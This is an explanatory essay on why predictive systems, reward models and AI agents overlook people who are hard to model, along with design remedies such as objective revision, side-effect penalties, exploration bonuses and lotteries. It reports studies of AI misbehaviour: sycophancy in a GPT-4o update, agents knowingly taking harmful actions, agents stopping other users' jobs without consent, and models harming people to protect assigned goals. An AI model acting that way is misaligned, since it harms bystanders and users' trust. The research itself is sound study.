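prediction-access ratio = gain from serving more people / gain from better prediction.

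Suppose an office wants to find the neediest 20% of its clients and has time to interview 20% of them. Its predictions explain a quarter of the variation in need. If need and prediction errors follow normal distributions, the office will find about 44% of the neediest group. Interviewing 40% of clients would raise this to 69%, while improving the predictions to explain 45% of the variation would raise it to 54%. The gain from more interviews is about 2.4 times the gain from better predictions, so the office should hire more interviewers unless that costs more than 2.4 times as much as improving the predictions.

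Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues prove that, under the conditions in which most such programmes operate, a small increase in the share of people a programme can help does at least as much good as an equal increase in the share of the variation in outcomes that its predictions explain. Better prediction matters most when existing predictions are almost worthless, or when they are almost perfect and the programme can help just as many people as are in need.

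They then tested this on records of 274,515 German jobseekers, trying to identify the roughly 15% who would be out of work for more than a year. Their machine-learning model explained only 15% of the variation in how long people stayed unemployed, which is typical for predictions about people's lives. An office that used it to choose a tenth of jobseekers to interview would find 28% of the long-term unemployed. It would find 56% by interviewing a quarter of jobseekers, and would have to interview about 40% to find three-quarters. A much simpler model that fits on a sheet of paper reached only 1% to 8% fewer of the long-term unemployed.

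These results cover jobseekers as a whole. When Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues simulate better predictions, they reduce everyone's errors by the same proportion and leave uneven improvements to future work. The home-care example shows why that matters for people who are hard to predict. The table gives the chance that someone in the neediest tenth of their group gets a place when the city shrinks its estimates correctly.

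| Policy | Established residents | Newcomers | Both groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Places for 10% of applicants | 77% | 39% | 58% |
| Places for 20% of applicants | 93% | 65% | 79% |
| Places for 10%, with four assessments for everyone | 68% | 68% | 68% |

Doubling the number of places does the most good overall, as Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues would expect. But newcomers do slightly better if they each get three more assessments instead, while established residents do worse. An agency that looked only at the total could reasonably spend all its money on more places. That would help the hard-to-predict group a great deal but still leave it well behind.

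### People with no data at all

Some programmes have no data on part of the population. Suppose an aid agency has enough money to help a fifth of households and uses mobile-phone records to predict how poor they are, but a tenth of households have no phone. If the agency ranks only the households in its data, those without phones get nothing.

A more careful agency would apply shrinkage and estimate the need of every household without a phone as the average for such households. Either all of them would then get aid or none would. Suppose phone records explain a quarter of the variation in need among phone owners. If households without phones are needier by one standard deviation on average, they all get aid, including those that are fairly well off. If they are needier by only 0.3 standard deviations, none of them get aid, although an agency that knew everyone's need would help about 28%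 of them and 19% of phone owners. The second case is neglect, even though the agency knows that households without phones are needier on average and has made no statistical mistake.

A better phone-based model would not help, because it could not make predictions for households without phones. Visiting a sample of these households would improve the estimate of their average need but would not show which of them were poorest. To find out, the agency would have to visit them all or collect other data on each one.

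### Systems that decline to decide

A system can also refuse to make a prediction when it is unsure, as some credit scoring systems already do. Bakker and colleagues explain that FICO, the main rival to VantageScore, requires an account that has been open for at least six months and updated within the past six. VantageScore 4.0 has no such rule and scores more people with little credit history. Refusing to score someone avoids a bad estimate, but some lenders might then ask for bank statements while others might reject anyone without a score.

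Suppose the city in the home-care example again has no fixed number of places and helps everyone whose need is above 1.28, which is the top 10% of each group. Its software decides a case only if it estimates at least a 90% chance that its answer is right, and refers the rest to nurses.

| Software's response | Established residents | Newcomers |
|---|---|---|
| Accepts | 1.9% | 0.1% |
| Refers to a nurse | 19.5% | 29.7% |
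| Rejects | 78.6% | 70.2% |

Newcomers get more attention from nurses because the software leaves more of their cases undecided. This helps newcomers if the nurses have time to assess every referral properly. If there are too few nurses and an undecided case counts as a rejection, the city accepts only one in every thousand newcomers, although a hundred qualify. The software's error rate could look excellent either way, because it would cover only the cases that the software decided.

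### What would people have decided instead?

Liu, Raji and colleagues (2025) argue in *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* that a prediction system should be compared with what the organization would do without it. Organizations without one often rely on priority categories and the judgment of whoever handles the case. In US housing programmes, for example, the categories combine health needs and local ties with older ideas about which poor people deserve help. Someone who is hard to predict may do well or badly under such rules, depending on whether they belong to a favoured category.

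The comparison is difficult because software is often introduced alongside other reforms. After New Jersey replaced much of its judges' discretion over bail with a risk assessment in 2017, pretrial detention fell by 67%, according to Liu and colleagues. They warn that it is hard to separate the effect of such tools from wider efforts to jail fewer people. Even if the tool caused most of the fall, the overall figure does not show whether defendants with little or misleading information on file benefited as much as others.

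In lending, too, human judgment has both helped and harmed minority applicants. Blattner and Nelson's results suggest that information from outside the score reduces wrongful rejections of these applicants. But Bakker and colleagues cite a large body of research that finds racial gaps in lending, especially where loan officers have discretion. Minority applicants may do best when a loan officer can add information that the score lacks but has to justify any decision that goes against the score.

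A person's involvement also helps only if they use the software's output. Liu and colleagues describe a large pilot study in which randomly chosen caseworkers were given a tool that recommended a programme for each jobseeker. The caseworkers largely ignored it. Hospital staff may stop paying attention to software warnings if there are too many. One widely used system for detecting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, raised an alert for 18% of all hospital patients but missed 67% of those with sepsis.

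## Do language models and AI agents overlook people outside the conversation?

Language models, the software behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, have a much less specific target than credit scores, which predict one outcome that their developers chose in advance. After training a language model on a huge body of text, developers train it further on two kinds of feedback. For some tasks, a program can check the result, for example by running code to see whether it works. For other tasks, users, hired raters or other language models compare answers and pick the better one. Developers then fit a reward model, which predicts these choices by scoring each answer, and train the language model to produce answers that score highly.

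Suppose a landlord asks a chatbot for a letter that will persuade a tenant to move out. The landlord can rate the letter, but the tenant will probably never know that a chatbot wrote it. The tenant's interests can affect this stage of training only if raters imagine receiving such a letter, or if the developer's rules tell raters or models to consider those interests. Animals and future generations can't rate anything, so they always depend on raters imagining their interests or on the developer's rules.

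Imagining the effect on the tenant may not be enough to stop a rater from preferring a harmful letter. Suppose the letter benefits the landlord by 3 and harms the tenant by 5. A rater who counts only half of the tenant's loss sees a net gain of 0.5 and prefers the letter to no letter, even though it does more harm than good. This is neglect if the rater underestimates the harm, but not if the rater understands the harm and cares more about landlords.

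*SpecEval* (2025) describes an April 2025 update to OpenAI's GPT-4o that used thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT users. The ratings pulled the model toward excessive sycophancy, which OpenAI's published rules discouraged. A chatbot that flatters a landlord is unlikely to present the tenant's side, but the incident does not show that anyone outside a conversation was harmed.

### When raters disagree

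Even people who do rate answers can lose out when developers pool the ratings. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) studies "hidden context", which is anything that affects a rating but is missing from the reward model's input. In one hypothetical example, a chatbot advises American students on applying to college. Most of its users come from well-off families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, which helps low-income students pay for college. The chatbot therefore learns to mention the grant less often, which slightly helps most users and badly hurts the students who need it.

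Suppose three students compare an answer that mentions the grant with one that doesn't. Two of them find the extra paragraph a nuisance that costs them 1 each, while the third would gain 10. Mentioning the grant would raise their total welfare by 8, but the students report only which answer they prefer, so the answer without the grant wins two comparisons out of three. The standard formula for turning such choices into scores is

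P(A preferred to B) = e^u(A) / (e^u(A) + e^u(B)),

where u is the score. To match the two-thirds, the answer without the grant must score about 0.69 higher. It would score the same amount higher if the third student stood to gain 1,000.

The result can change when there are more answers to compare. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that, with unlimited data, the reward model ranks answers by their Borda count, which is the average share of comparisons an answer wins against the others. Suppose the students also see two clumsily written answers that mention the grant. The first two students rank these last, while the third prefers all three answers that mention the grant to the one that doesn't. The answer without the grant now wins 67% of its comparisons and the well-written answer with it wins 78%, so the reward model ranks the well-written answer first, although no student has changed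 their mind. If either of the first two students falsely ranked the well-written answer last, the answer without the grant would come first again.

A minority's influence therefore depends partly on which other answers raters see. Siththaranjan and colleagues also prove that no method can always recover average welfare from comparisons like these, however many it has. The ranking is correct if the disagreement is random noise that affects every answer in the same way. They add that giving little weight to strong preferences can be good, because the people with the most extreme preferences may want something dangerous.

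Siththaranjan and colleagues also tested pooled ratings on real data, using comparisons published by Anthropic, the company that makes Claude. Raters had picked the more helpful answer in half of the comparisons and the more harmless one in the other half. The reward models were then tested on pairs of answers to prompts designed to trick a chatbot into doing harm. A model trained only on the helpfulness ratings scored the harmful answer higher 52.4% of the time, compared with 3.7% for one trained only on the harmlessness ratings and 25.1% for one trained on both. The victims of a harmful answer are often people who will never rate it, so raters who look for harm partly represent their interests. But the model trained only on the harmlessness ratings was no better than chance at identifying the more helpful answer.

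OpenAI's latest rules may reduce the problem for users. They cover how its models should use past conversations and memories to understand what a person wants, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026). A chatbot with a record that a student's family has little money can mention the grant to that student without bothering the others. It is less likely to have a similar record about the landlord's tenant.

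### Harm that nobody mentions

An AI agent is a language model that can act, for example by clicking buttons or sending messages. *SEAM* (2026) tests agents that operate a computer in situations where the harm lies "between screens", so an agent has to connect several pieces of information to notice it. Across ten combinations of model and settings, the agents took the harmful action in an average of 65% of the cases about vulnerable people. This was the highest rate among six groups of cases. The lowest was 48%, for privacy, consent and safeguarding. Settings mattered more than the type of case. One model took the harmful action in 73% of the cases about vulnerable people with one setting and 19% with another. *SEAM* groups its cases by type of harm, so the results don't show whether agents treat people outside the conversation worse than users.

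*Safety for Whom?* (2026) tests assistants that receive sound and images from the user's point of view. When people spoke their requests, most models gave unsafe responses less often than their own average if the harm was physical or financial, and more often if it was psychological or a breach of privacy. For physical harm, Gemini-3-flash's rate was 28.2 percentage points below its average, and for psychological harm it was 17.2 points above. Models may be worse at recognizing psychological harm and breaches of privacy. Their developers may also have worked harder on preventing physical and financial harm.

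Researchers have tested models' attitudes to animals mostly by asking the models questions. *Your AI Travel Agent Would Book You a Bullfight* (2026) cites a 2025 benchmark in which leading models recognized speciesist statements, which discount animals' interests because of their species, but rarely condemned them. This may reflect the values of the people who write and rate the models' training text. If so, better information about animals would not change it.

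A model can also use the vocabulary of animal welfare fluently without giving animals any weight. *Assert, don't describe* (2026) addresses this with pairs of conclusions that share most of their wording. One conclusion favors the animal, while the other acknowledges the concern but goes against the animal, for instance by deferring to existing practice.

A model that sides with animals in writing might not do so when it has a task to finish. *Your AI Travel Agent Would Book You a Bullfight* points out that the earlier tests score only text, including one that checks whether a model keeps its position through three rounds of pushback. The paper instead tests agents that use tools, on tasks that implicitly involve animal welfare. For example, a person planning a holiday that could include a bullfight may not think to mention the bull's welfare.

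### One agent for each user

Giving everyone their own agent might help people who lose because no model is working for them. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) compared this with a single agent serving everyone, using 77 scenarios in four simulated settings and up to five models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Alibaba. In every scenario, the users needed the same limited resource and could not all have what they wanted.

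In one setting, 4 to 16 researchers shared an overnight computing budget that was too small for all their jobs. In another, four programmers wanted their fixes added to shared software before a deadline. In a third, urgent patients called a fully booked clinic, where an agent could fit them in only by moving a routine patient to another day. In the fourth, groups of 4 to 16 people shared a food order or a booking, and one member had a special request, such as ordering only a side dish.

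The table shows results for two Claude models when agents could message each other. The budget and software figures are shares of the best achievable value. The clinic figures are the share of cases in which the urgent patient got an appointment in time and the displaced patient got a new one.

| Setting | Opus 5, one agent for everyone | Opus 5, one agent each | Sonnet 5, one agent for everyone | Sonnet 5, one agent each |
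|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computing budget | 64% | 30% | 32% | 12% |
| Shared software | 92% | 81% | 93% | 78% |
| Clinic | 84.3% | 70.5% | 74.2% | 65.3% |

In the shared orders and bookings, a single agent met the special request about twice as often as a team did. Teams that could not send messages did even worse there, and in the budget setting they achieved 7% of the best value with Opus 5 and 2% with Sonnet 5. In the clinic, however, Opus 5 teams did better without messages, perhaps because the agents could still read shared patient notes.

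Some researchers had agents that never acted. The share of Sonnet 5 agents that ever acted fell from 66% to 10% as the number of researchers rose from 4 to 16. Agents running on OpenAI's and Alibaba's models stopped or shrank other researchers' jobs without consent 3.9 to 7.1 times per run, while Opus 5 agents never did. Runs with this interference usually had higher total scores, so an auditor who looked only at the total would have approved of the interference.

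Some losses in groups of AI agents are unrelated to anyone's interests. *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (2026) studied groups of nine agents that could complete up to eight jobs between them. With one model, groups completed 6.00 jobs on average. The average fell to 5.12 when every agent also received the same number in its instructions, and rose to 7.25 when each received a different number. The different numbers probably helped by stopping identical agents from all making the same choice.

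### Poor information or loyalty to the user?

Unlike the members of a team, the single agent in *Worse Together* knew what everyone wanted and worked for all of them. The overall results therefore can't show whether teams did worse because other users were hard to model or because each agent was loyal to its own user, but some of the more detailed results can.

In the clinic, Paliskara and colleagues varied how the information arrived but kept each agent's loyalty the same. When patients explained everything in one call, teams using OpenAI's GPT-5.6-sol succeeded 92.8% of the time, compared with 96.8% for the single agent. When patients spread the same kind of information over two to five calls, which made their cases harder to piece together, the teams' success rate fell to 56.9%, while the single agent's was 92.6%.

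Opus 5 teams had a different problem, because their results barely changed when the information was scattered. For 57% of the patients they failed in those scenarios, the agent handling the case had all the relevant facts. Loyalty to the caller doesn't explain these failures either, since the agents were failing their own callers. They often offered the caller a later date instead of moving a routine patient's appointment, so the person outside the conversation did better than the caller. Three extra instructions, including one to insist on a same-day appointment, raised the teams' success rate to 95.3%, compared with 84.3% for the single agent without those instructions.

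Missing information did matter for the shared orders and bookings. Someone had nearly always sent the special request to the agent that placed the order, but in a third to a half of runs the agent had not received the message before it acted. Orders respected the request 56% to 68% of the time when the agent had received the message, compared with 19% to 36% when it had not. Paliskara and colleagues then reran failed cases with a check that stopped agents from ordering before they had read their messages. Opus 5 teams met the request in 73.1% of these cases with the check, compared with 45.5% when they tried again without it. This comes close to the test for neglect, because the check gave the agents more information without changing whom they worked for.

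In the computing setting, Claude teams of every size did better with a lead agent that had no jobs of its own and was responsible for the total. With an instruction to rank jobs by value, teams of four and eight even outperformed the single agent. This suggests the teams had lacked a shared objective, though the lead may also have helped by gathering information.

The study is limited evidence about outsiders because every user had an agent. A tenant without one might do worse than any of those users. Paliskara and colleagues also designed the scenarios around scarcity, and they used Claude models to judge whether agents had consented to interference but did not check those judgments against people's.

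*SEAM* offers some support for both explanations. According to its subtitle, agents "know the harm between screens, and commit it anyway", which suggests that ignorance isn't the cause. But agents also took the harmful action more often when they had to aggregate information (62%) than when they had to link a fact to the right person or thing (43%), so harder inferences may have played a part. A cleaner test would keep the agent's goal the same and vary only whether it is told about the harm. *Characterizing When Language Models Take Harmful Actions to Protect Their Assigned Goals* (2026) includes conditions of this kind. Its harms include a ten-minute delay to non-urgent help and a serious injury that results from withholding urgent help.

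### What developers tell their models to do

Developers give absent people some protection in their written rules, but they also ask models to favour the user. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026) distinguishes the people Claude acts for from those whose interests it should merely take into account. It compares Claude to a contractor who builds what clients want but "won't violate safety codes that protect others". In a negotiation, Claude should be honest and considerate toward the other side "without representing their interests". The document also lists animal welfare among the values Claude should weigh.

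Under these rules, Claude could help the landlord write a persuasive letter but should not help deceive the tenant. The rules deliberately give the tenant less weight, so this is not neglect. But Anthropic wants Claude to consider how likely, severe and widespread a harm would be, and Claude could still neglect the tenant by giving too little weight to harms that are hard to foresee. Anthropic also wants Claude to take more care when vulnerable people may be involved, which should reduce this risk.

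OpenAI's Model Spec, its public rulebook for models, also starts with the user. The 2025 version (OpenAI, 2025) told models to follow instructions except in specific categories of harm. The October 2026 version names five values. The foundation among them is "faithfulness to human intent", while another, care, includes attending to the circumstances of those affected. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* explains that benefiting humanity is the company's goal, not one for its models to "pursue autonomously". Otherwise, the company would have to settle very broad moral questions for everyone.

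Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, points out that users can now override the spec's rule on controlling side effects, which they could not do before. Mowshowitz consulted Claude Opus, and its answer was that this made no practical difference. Mowshowitz also complains that many of the new examples have obvious answers, so they don't show what a model should do when the values conflict.

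There is a good argument for chatbots being loyal to their users. Lawyers represent one side, and a chatbot that weighed the landlord's and the tenant's interests equally would be a poor advocate for either. The tenant could also ask a chatbot to draft a reply. But this argument works best when both sides have comparable help, and it does not cover animals or future people. *Worse Together* also suggests that a group can do badly even when everyone has an agent.

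Models may not follow their developers' rules. OpenAI admits that its models "do not yet fully reflect" the new Spec, according to *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* (Constantin, 2026). *SpecEval* tests models against their developers' own rules and reports significant gaps, but it predates both current rulebooks and covers much more than the treatment of outsiders. There is little direct evidence on whether models obey the rules that protect people who aren't users.

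### Does uneven progress leave particular people behind?

Christiano argued in 2019 that machine learning favours goals whose results are easy to measure. If he is right, AI should improve faster on tasks with checkable answers than on open-ended ones.

Training works well for code and mathematics because a program can check the answer at once, but it is harder when success is poorly defined or takes a long time to confirm. Recent tests by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, fit this pattern. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff judged none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

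Such a gap could disadvantage people who mostly need help with open-ended tasks. A programmer finds out within minutes whether an agent's code runs, but a social worker may wait years to learn whether a plan for a child was good, and the child may never rate it. People outside the conversation could also lose out when a task is easy to check. For example, a test of a landlord's rent-collection software can confirm that it sends reminders on time without measuring how they affect tenants.

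However, METR compared tasks, not groups of people, and most people need help of both kinds. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) expect the pace of AI's effects on society to depend more on how quickly people and organizations change than on how quickly capabilities improve, so a gap in what AI can do may not lead to an equal gap in how much people benefit. Slower progress alone also doesn't leave people worse off. A social worker whose chatbot improves a little each year gains less than the programmer does, but the child they help is worse off only if something else changes, for example if the council moves money from social work to services that software can measure.

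## Which design changes bring hard-to-model parties back into a machine's decisions?

A remedy has to match the reason someone is hard to model. Better noise measurements would not help the child at the bedroom window, because the bus planners' objective leaves the child out. Adding the home-care newcomers to the objective would change nothing, because they are already in it.

### Revising the objective

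If a machine tends to sacrifice whatever its objective omits, its designer could forbid it to change those things. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that, in their model, every gain in the objective is an equal gain in true utility as long as the omitted attributes stay unchanged and the objective values the others correctly.

In the four-party example, however, this rule keeps total welfare at 16, although 20 is possible. The third and fourth parties start at 7 each and use 98 of the 100 available units, so freezing them leaves the first two at 1 each. A freeze is also hard to build, because the designer has to protect a large set of attributes without knowing what they all are.

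The alternative is to let the machine take from omitted parties but revise its objective at regular intervals. Suppose an objective has room for only two parties at a time. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's rule is to include the parties with the highest sensitivity, where

sensitivity = extra utility from a little more welfare / extra resources it takes.

In the four-party example, a party with welfare s has a sensitivity of 1/(2s), which is 0.5 for the parties at 1 and 0.07 for those at 7. The designer should therefore start by naming the two parties at 1. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that total utility then rises for a while, provided that the machine takes from omitted parties only when this helps the named ones. The designer has to step in again before the ranking of sensitivities changes.

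Revision alone may not reach the best outcome. Suppose the machine takes only from the third party. Once the first three parties are at 4.12 each and the fourth is still at 7, the first three tie for the two places in the objective and the guarantee no longer holds. The total is then 19.4.

Combining revision with a freeze solves this problem. At each review, the designer names the parties with the highest and lowest sensitivity and freezes everyone else. From the original starting point, the first round moves one pair from 1 and 7 to 5 and 5, and the second round does the same for the other pair, bringing the total to 20. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that this method always converges on the best outcome, as long as further gains never take fewer resources or become more valuable as they accumulate.

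However, the designer must know every party's sensitivity at each review, including parties the objective currently omits. The model limits how many parties an objective can include, but not what the designer knows. When a navigation app fills a quiet street with traffic, someone has to tell the designers before they can fix it. A complaints form for people who don't use the app would probably help residents more than a monthly review of drivers' journey times.

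Reviews must also keep up with how quickly the machine acts. If the app can redirect traffic within an hour but its designers revise the objective only every three months, the guarantee doesn't help the residents.

### Penalties for side effects

A designer who can't list the omitted parties can instead discourage large changes in general. Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues (2021), in *Be Considerate*, describe the usual method, which subtracts a penalty from the machine's reward:

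new reward = usual reward − β × deviation.

The deviation measures how far the world has moved from a baseline, such as the state it would be in if the machine had done nothing, and β sets the strength of the penalty. One version, relative reachability, counts how many states of the world the machine can no longer reach. Breaking a vase raises this count because the machine cannot put it back together.

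Another version, attainable utility preservation, penalizes changes in the machine's ability to pursue a set of other goals, which designers can choose at random. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) explains that an action that greatly affects many other goals probably affects the true one too. The paper replaces the fixed penalty strength with one that adjusts while the system runs, and gives formal guarantees on how often the system will break its limits.

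Both versions measure what the machine can still do. Routing software that sends cars past 500 homes can still pursue other goals as well as before, so the penalty could be close to zero no matter how much the residents lose.

Alamdari and colleagues instead reward the machine for how well others fare:

new reward = α₁ × own reward + α₂ × expected reward of others.

The test used a simple grid world where two agents each have to make a box and there is only one key to the factory. Each step costs a point. With α₁ fixed at 1, the first agent's behaviour changes twice as α₂ rises.

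| Weight on the second agent (α₂) | First agent's score | Second agent's score | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.011 | −24 | −123 | −147 |
| 0.011 to 1 | −25 | −33 | −58 |
| Above 1 | −33 | −25 | −58 |

At the lowest values of α₂, the weight on the second agent's outcomes, the first agent leaves with the key and the second can't finish. The first agent loses 1 point by returning the key and saves the second 90, so it returns the key once α₂ is above 1/90. When α₂ is above 1, the first agent lets the second use the key first. Any weight between about 1% and 100% produces the same behaviour, which suggests that a rough weight is good enough when a small sacrifice can avoid a large harm.

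Putting too much weight on one party can hurt someone else. In another example, an agent gives a garden's owner ten times the normal weight. The agent gives up 50 points to build a fence, which forces a third agent to take a longer route.

The method also needs a probability distribution over what other people value. Alamdari and colleagues do not address how to obtain a realistic one, and the distribution would be least reliable for people who are hard to model.

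*When Assisting One Disempowers Another* (Yang, Cakmak and colleagues, 2025) measures empowerment, which is how much a person's own actions affect what happens next. This measure doesn't require knowing anyone's goals. Suppose someone picks at random between four doors that lead to four different rooms. Their choice carries 2 bits of information about where they will end up. If an assistant rearranges the building so that every door leads to the same room, their choice carries none. A penalty based on reachability might miss this loss if the other rooms still existed and someone else could take the person there.

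Yang and colleagues simulated assistants that help one user in a grid world while a bystander pursues goals of their own. An assistant can move boxes out of the user's path and into the bystander's path. The bystander had less empowerment than with a reference assistant in 27% to 96% of the randomly generated layouts, depending on the assistant's objective and abilities. More capable assistants did not always do more harm.

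A designer could add the bystander's empowerment to the objective without asking what the bystander wants. But empowerment is not the same as welfare, since a night bus can wake a child who needs quiet to sleep without taking away any of the child's choices.

### Better data where measurement is worst

In the home-care example, the city could give three more assessments to only the quarter of newcomers with the highest first scores. This would cost a quarter as much as reassessing every newcomer, and would find about 85% of those the city would have selected after reassessing everyone. The other 15% would not be reassessed because their first scores were unluckily low.

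When nobody can collect more data, developers can still change how a model learns from the data they have. Wang and Chen (2026), in *End-to-End Fairness Optimization with Fair Decision-Focused Learning*, tried this on the records of 48,784 patients that Obermeyer and colleagues had used to study racial bias in a health program. Their models predicted how much each patient would benefit from care and used the predictions to divide a budget. Wang and Chen constructed the "true" benefits themselves from patients' chronic conditions and avoidable medical costs.

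They measured the gap in prediction error between Black patients and other patients, and "regret", which is how far an allocation falls short of the one the system would make using the true benefits.

A model trained only to produce good allocations had an error gap of 71.0 between groups. Training it to narrow the gap as well cut this to 27.2 without increasing regret. However, training it for ordinary accuracy instead cut the gap to 27.3, so the fairness goal added almost nothing. The fairness goal made more difference in synthetic data where outcomes were noisier for one group, cutting the gap from 0.176 to 0.102, while the accuracy goal cut it only to 0.150.

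In the patient data, narrowing the error gap made the predictions more equal in quality, but regret stayed at 0.129, so the allocations were no better by the system's own standard. A developer who reports a smaller error gap has therefore not shown that anyone received better treatment.

### Exploration bonuses in hiring

The best evidence on exploration bonuses is *Hiring as Exploration* (Li, Raymond and Bergman, 2025), which covers 88,666 applications for jobs in consulting, financial analysis and data science at a large US company between January 2016 and April 2019. The company interviewed about 5% of applicants and hired about a tenth of those it interviewed. Black and Hispanic people made up 13% of applicants but less than 5% of hires.

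Li and colleagues built two algorithms to choose whom to interview. The standard one picks the applicants who seem most likely to be hired. The other adds an exploration bonus. Both update their predictions as results come in.

| Who chooses the interviewees | Black or Hispanic share of interviewees | Share of interviewees hired |
|---|---|---|
| Human recruiters | 9.4% | 10% |
| Standard algorithm | 4.2% | 32% |
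| Algorithm with exploration bonus | 24.3% | 27% |

The hiring rates for the algorithms are estimates, because nobody knows how an applicant would have done in an interview that never took place. Li and colleagues inferred these results from similar applicants who were interviewed. The estimates would be misleading if recruiters could spot strengths that the data do not show. The company assigns applicants to recruiters at random, so Li and colleagues could check this by comparing applicants selected by strict and lenient recruiters. Those who got past strict recruiters did no better, which suggests that recruiters had little extra insight.

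The algorithm with the bonus did better than the human recruiters on both measures. Li and colleagues conclude that diversity need not reduce quality, which is fair when the comparison is with the recruiters. But the bonus led to about five fewer hires per hundred interviews than the standard algorithm. Giving up some of those hires may yield useful information. In an extension, Li and colleagues found that exploration helped the algorithm learn about simulated changes in the quality of applicants.

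"Quality" here means being hired, so the algorithm learns to underrate any group that the company's interviewers underrate. Li and colleagues had performance ratings for only a few employees, but those ratings provided weak but encouraging evidence that the algorithms also picked people who did well in the job.

The study also used old records instead of letting an algorithm run the process. The algorithms could learn only from applicants the company had interviewed. Li and colleagues found no reports of firms using this approach.

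An exploration bonus suits interviews because an unsuccessful interview does an applicant little harm. A lender that approves borrowers it is unsure about to learn more about them may leave some with debts they can't repay. The bonus also works only if the outcome is measured. A regulator would learn nothing from it about the children who visit a renovated house if nobody tests them for lead.

### Favouring the worst-off

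People can agree about the facts and still disagree about how much weight each group should get. One answer is to maximize the welfare of whichever group is worst off, which is different from making groups equal. If two groups have welfare of 4 and 10, lowering the second to 4 makes them equal but helps nobody. A rule that favours the worst-off ranks 5 and 9 above both of those outcomes.

*First-See-Then-Design* (Gupta, Kalampalikis and colleagues, 2026) plots how much benefit the decision maker loses under each of these goals, so that the people involved can compare the options before choosing a rule. In German credit data, separate rules for each group could serve the worst-off group well while keeping about 98% of the lender's maximum benefit. Making the groups fully equal left the lender with less than 75% of it.

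Gupta and colleagues themselves chose what value to give a loan or a refusal, and they acknowledge that such values may be contested. This is a serious limitation for hard-to-model groups, because the optimizer can help only the group that appears worst off. If it estimates the welfare of three groups at 4, 5 and 6, but the third group's true welfare is 2, it will help the first group instead of the third.

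Favouring the worst-off can also make prediction errors matter more. Wang and Chen use a family of objectives in which a parameter, α, sets how strongly to favour people who benefit least. At α = 0, the whole budget goes to whoever gains most per dollar. At α = 1, everyone gets the same amount of money, whatever the predictions. As α grows without limit, the allocation approaches one in which everyone benefits equally.

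Suppose two patients share 12 hours of care, and each hour is worth 1 to the first patient and 2 to the second. Equalizing their benefits means giving them 8 hours and 4 hours, so both gain 8. If the model wrongly predicts that an hour is also worth 2 to the first patient, it gives them 6 hours each, and the first gains only 6 while the second gains 12. Shrinkage can cause this error when a patient is hard to predict. With α = 1, the patients would get 6 hours each whether or not the prediction was right.

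### Lotteries for close cases

A cutoff treats two people with nearly identical scores as though they were completely different. Gupta and colleagues replace it with a probability:

chance of approval = 1 / (1 + e^(−β × (score − γ))).

If γ is 0.5 and β is 20, someone with a score of 0.5 has a 50% chance. The chance is 27% at 0.45, 73% at 0.55 and 98% at 0.7. Randomness therefore matters mainly for scores near γ, and a higher β makes the rule more like a cutoff.

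Gupta and colleagues tested these lotteries on two synthetic datasets and three real ones. They measured how much of the possible range of trade-offs between fairness and the decision maker's benefit each type of rule could cover. When the goal was equality and everyone faced the same rule, lotteries raised this share from 0.01 to 0.30 in one set of loan data, but only from 0.29 to 0.31 in another. In hospital data, the share stayed at 0.16. When the goal was to help the worst-off group, lotteries never changed the share by more than 0.02.

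According to their theory, lotteries help with equality if the decision maker gains much more from a good approval than it loses from a bad one. They help the worst-off only if the decision maker's interests also conflict with those of at least one group.

A lottery does little for people whose scores are noisy. Suppose the city in the home-care example shrinks its estimates correctly, then draws lots among everyone whose estimated need is within 0.2 of the cutoff. The share of newcomers who get a place rises only from 7.4% to 7.5%, while the average need of the people selected falls from 1.42 to 1.38. The draw could still help the city learn how much home care helps, because chance decides who gets a place and the city can later compare winners and losers.

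### When fairness rules backfire

Designers often try to protect a group by requiring equal treatment of some kind. In *Designing Equitable Algorithms*, Chohlas-Wood, Coots and colleagues (2023) show that such rules can hurt the people they are meant to help. Their main example is diabetes screening, which is worthwhile for patients whose risk is above about 1.5%. They estimated risk using survey data on 18,000 Americans.

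A model that ignores race and ethnicity underestimates risk for Asian, Black and Hispanic patients. Nearly 14% of Asian patients would miss a screening they could expect to benefit from, and about 9% of white patients would get a screening expected to do them more harm than good. Underestimating risk helps many Black borrowers get a loan, but it can keep a patient from getting a medical test.

Screening every group at the same rate would also cause harm. To screen 85% of each group, doctors would have to test white patients whose risk is only 1% and turn away Asian patients whose risk is just under 2.5%. There is no shortage of tests, so this would benefit nobody.

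When resources are scarce, sharing them equally may be worth a smaller total benefit. Chohlas-Wood and colleagues imagine a city with $10,000 to spend on rides to court for people who might otherwise miss a hearing and face arrest. Black residents live farther from the courthouse, so their rides cost more. If the city maximizes attendance, 730 more people get to court and about 30% of the rides go to Black residents. If half the rides go to Black residents, 710 more people get to court. A city could reasonably accept 20 fewer appearances to share the rides equally.

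### A break-even test for machines

Some harms are too uncertain for any of these methods to handle, but a machine could apply regulators' break-even analysis to them. The procedure below is a proposal, not an established method.

Before acting, the machine would compare its preferred action with the best alternative that spares a named party:

break-even harm = difference in score / number of people or homes affected.

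Suppose routing software could save drivers a total of 4,000 minutes a day by sending traffic past 500 homes. That is a saving of 8 minutes a day for each home affected. If the noise, fumes and danger are worse for each household than losing 8 minutes a day, the software should not reroute the traffic.

The designers don't know the true harm, but they could set a plausible range in advance, perhaps by surveying people on other busy streets. If the range is 1 to 3 minutes, the software goes ahead. If it is 10 to 30, the software keeps the traffic away. If it is 2 to 20, the software refers the case to a person.

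The break-even harm per home depends on which alternative the route is compared with. Suppose another route would pass only 50 of the 500 homes and save drivers 3,800 minutes. The original route saves only 200 more minutes and exposes another 450 homes, so the break-even harm falls to about 27 seconds per home. Software that compared the original route only with doing nothing would not calculate this lower threshold.

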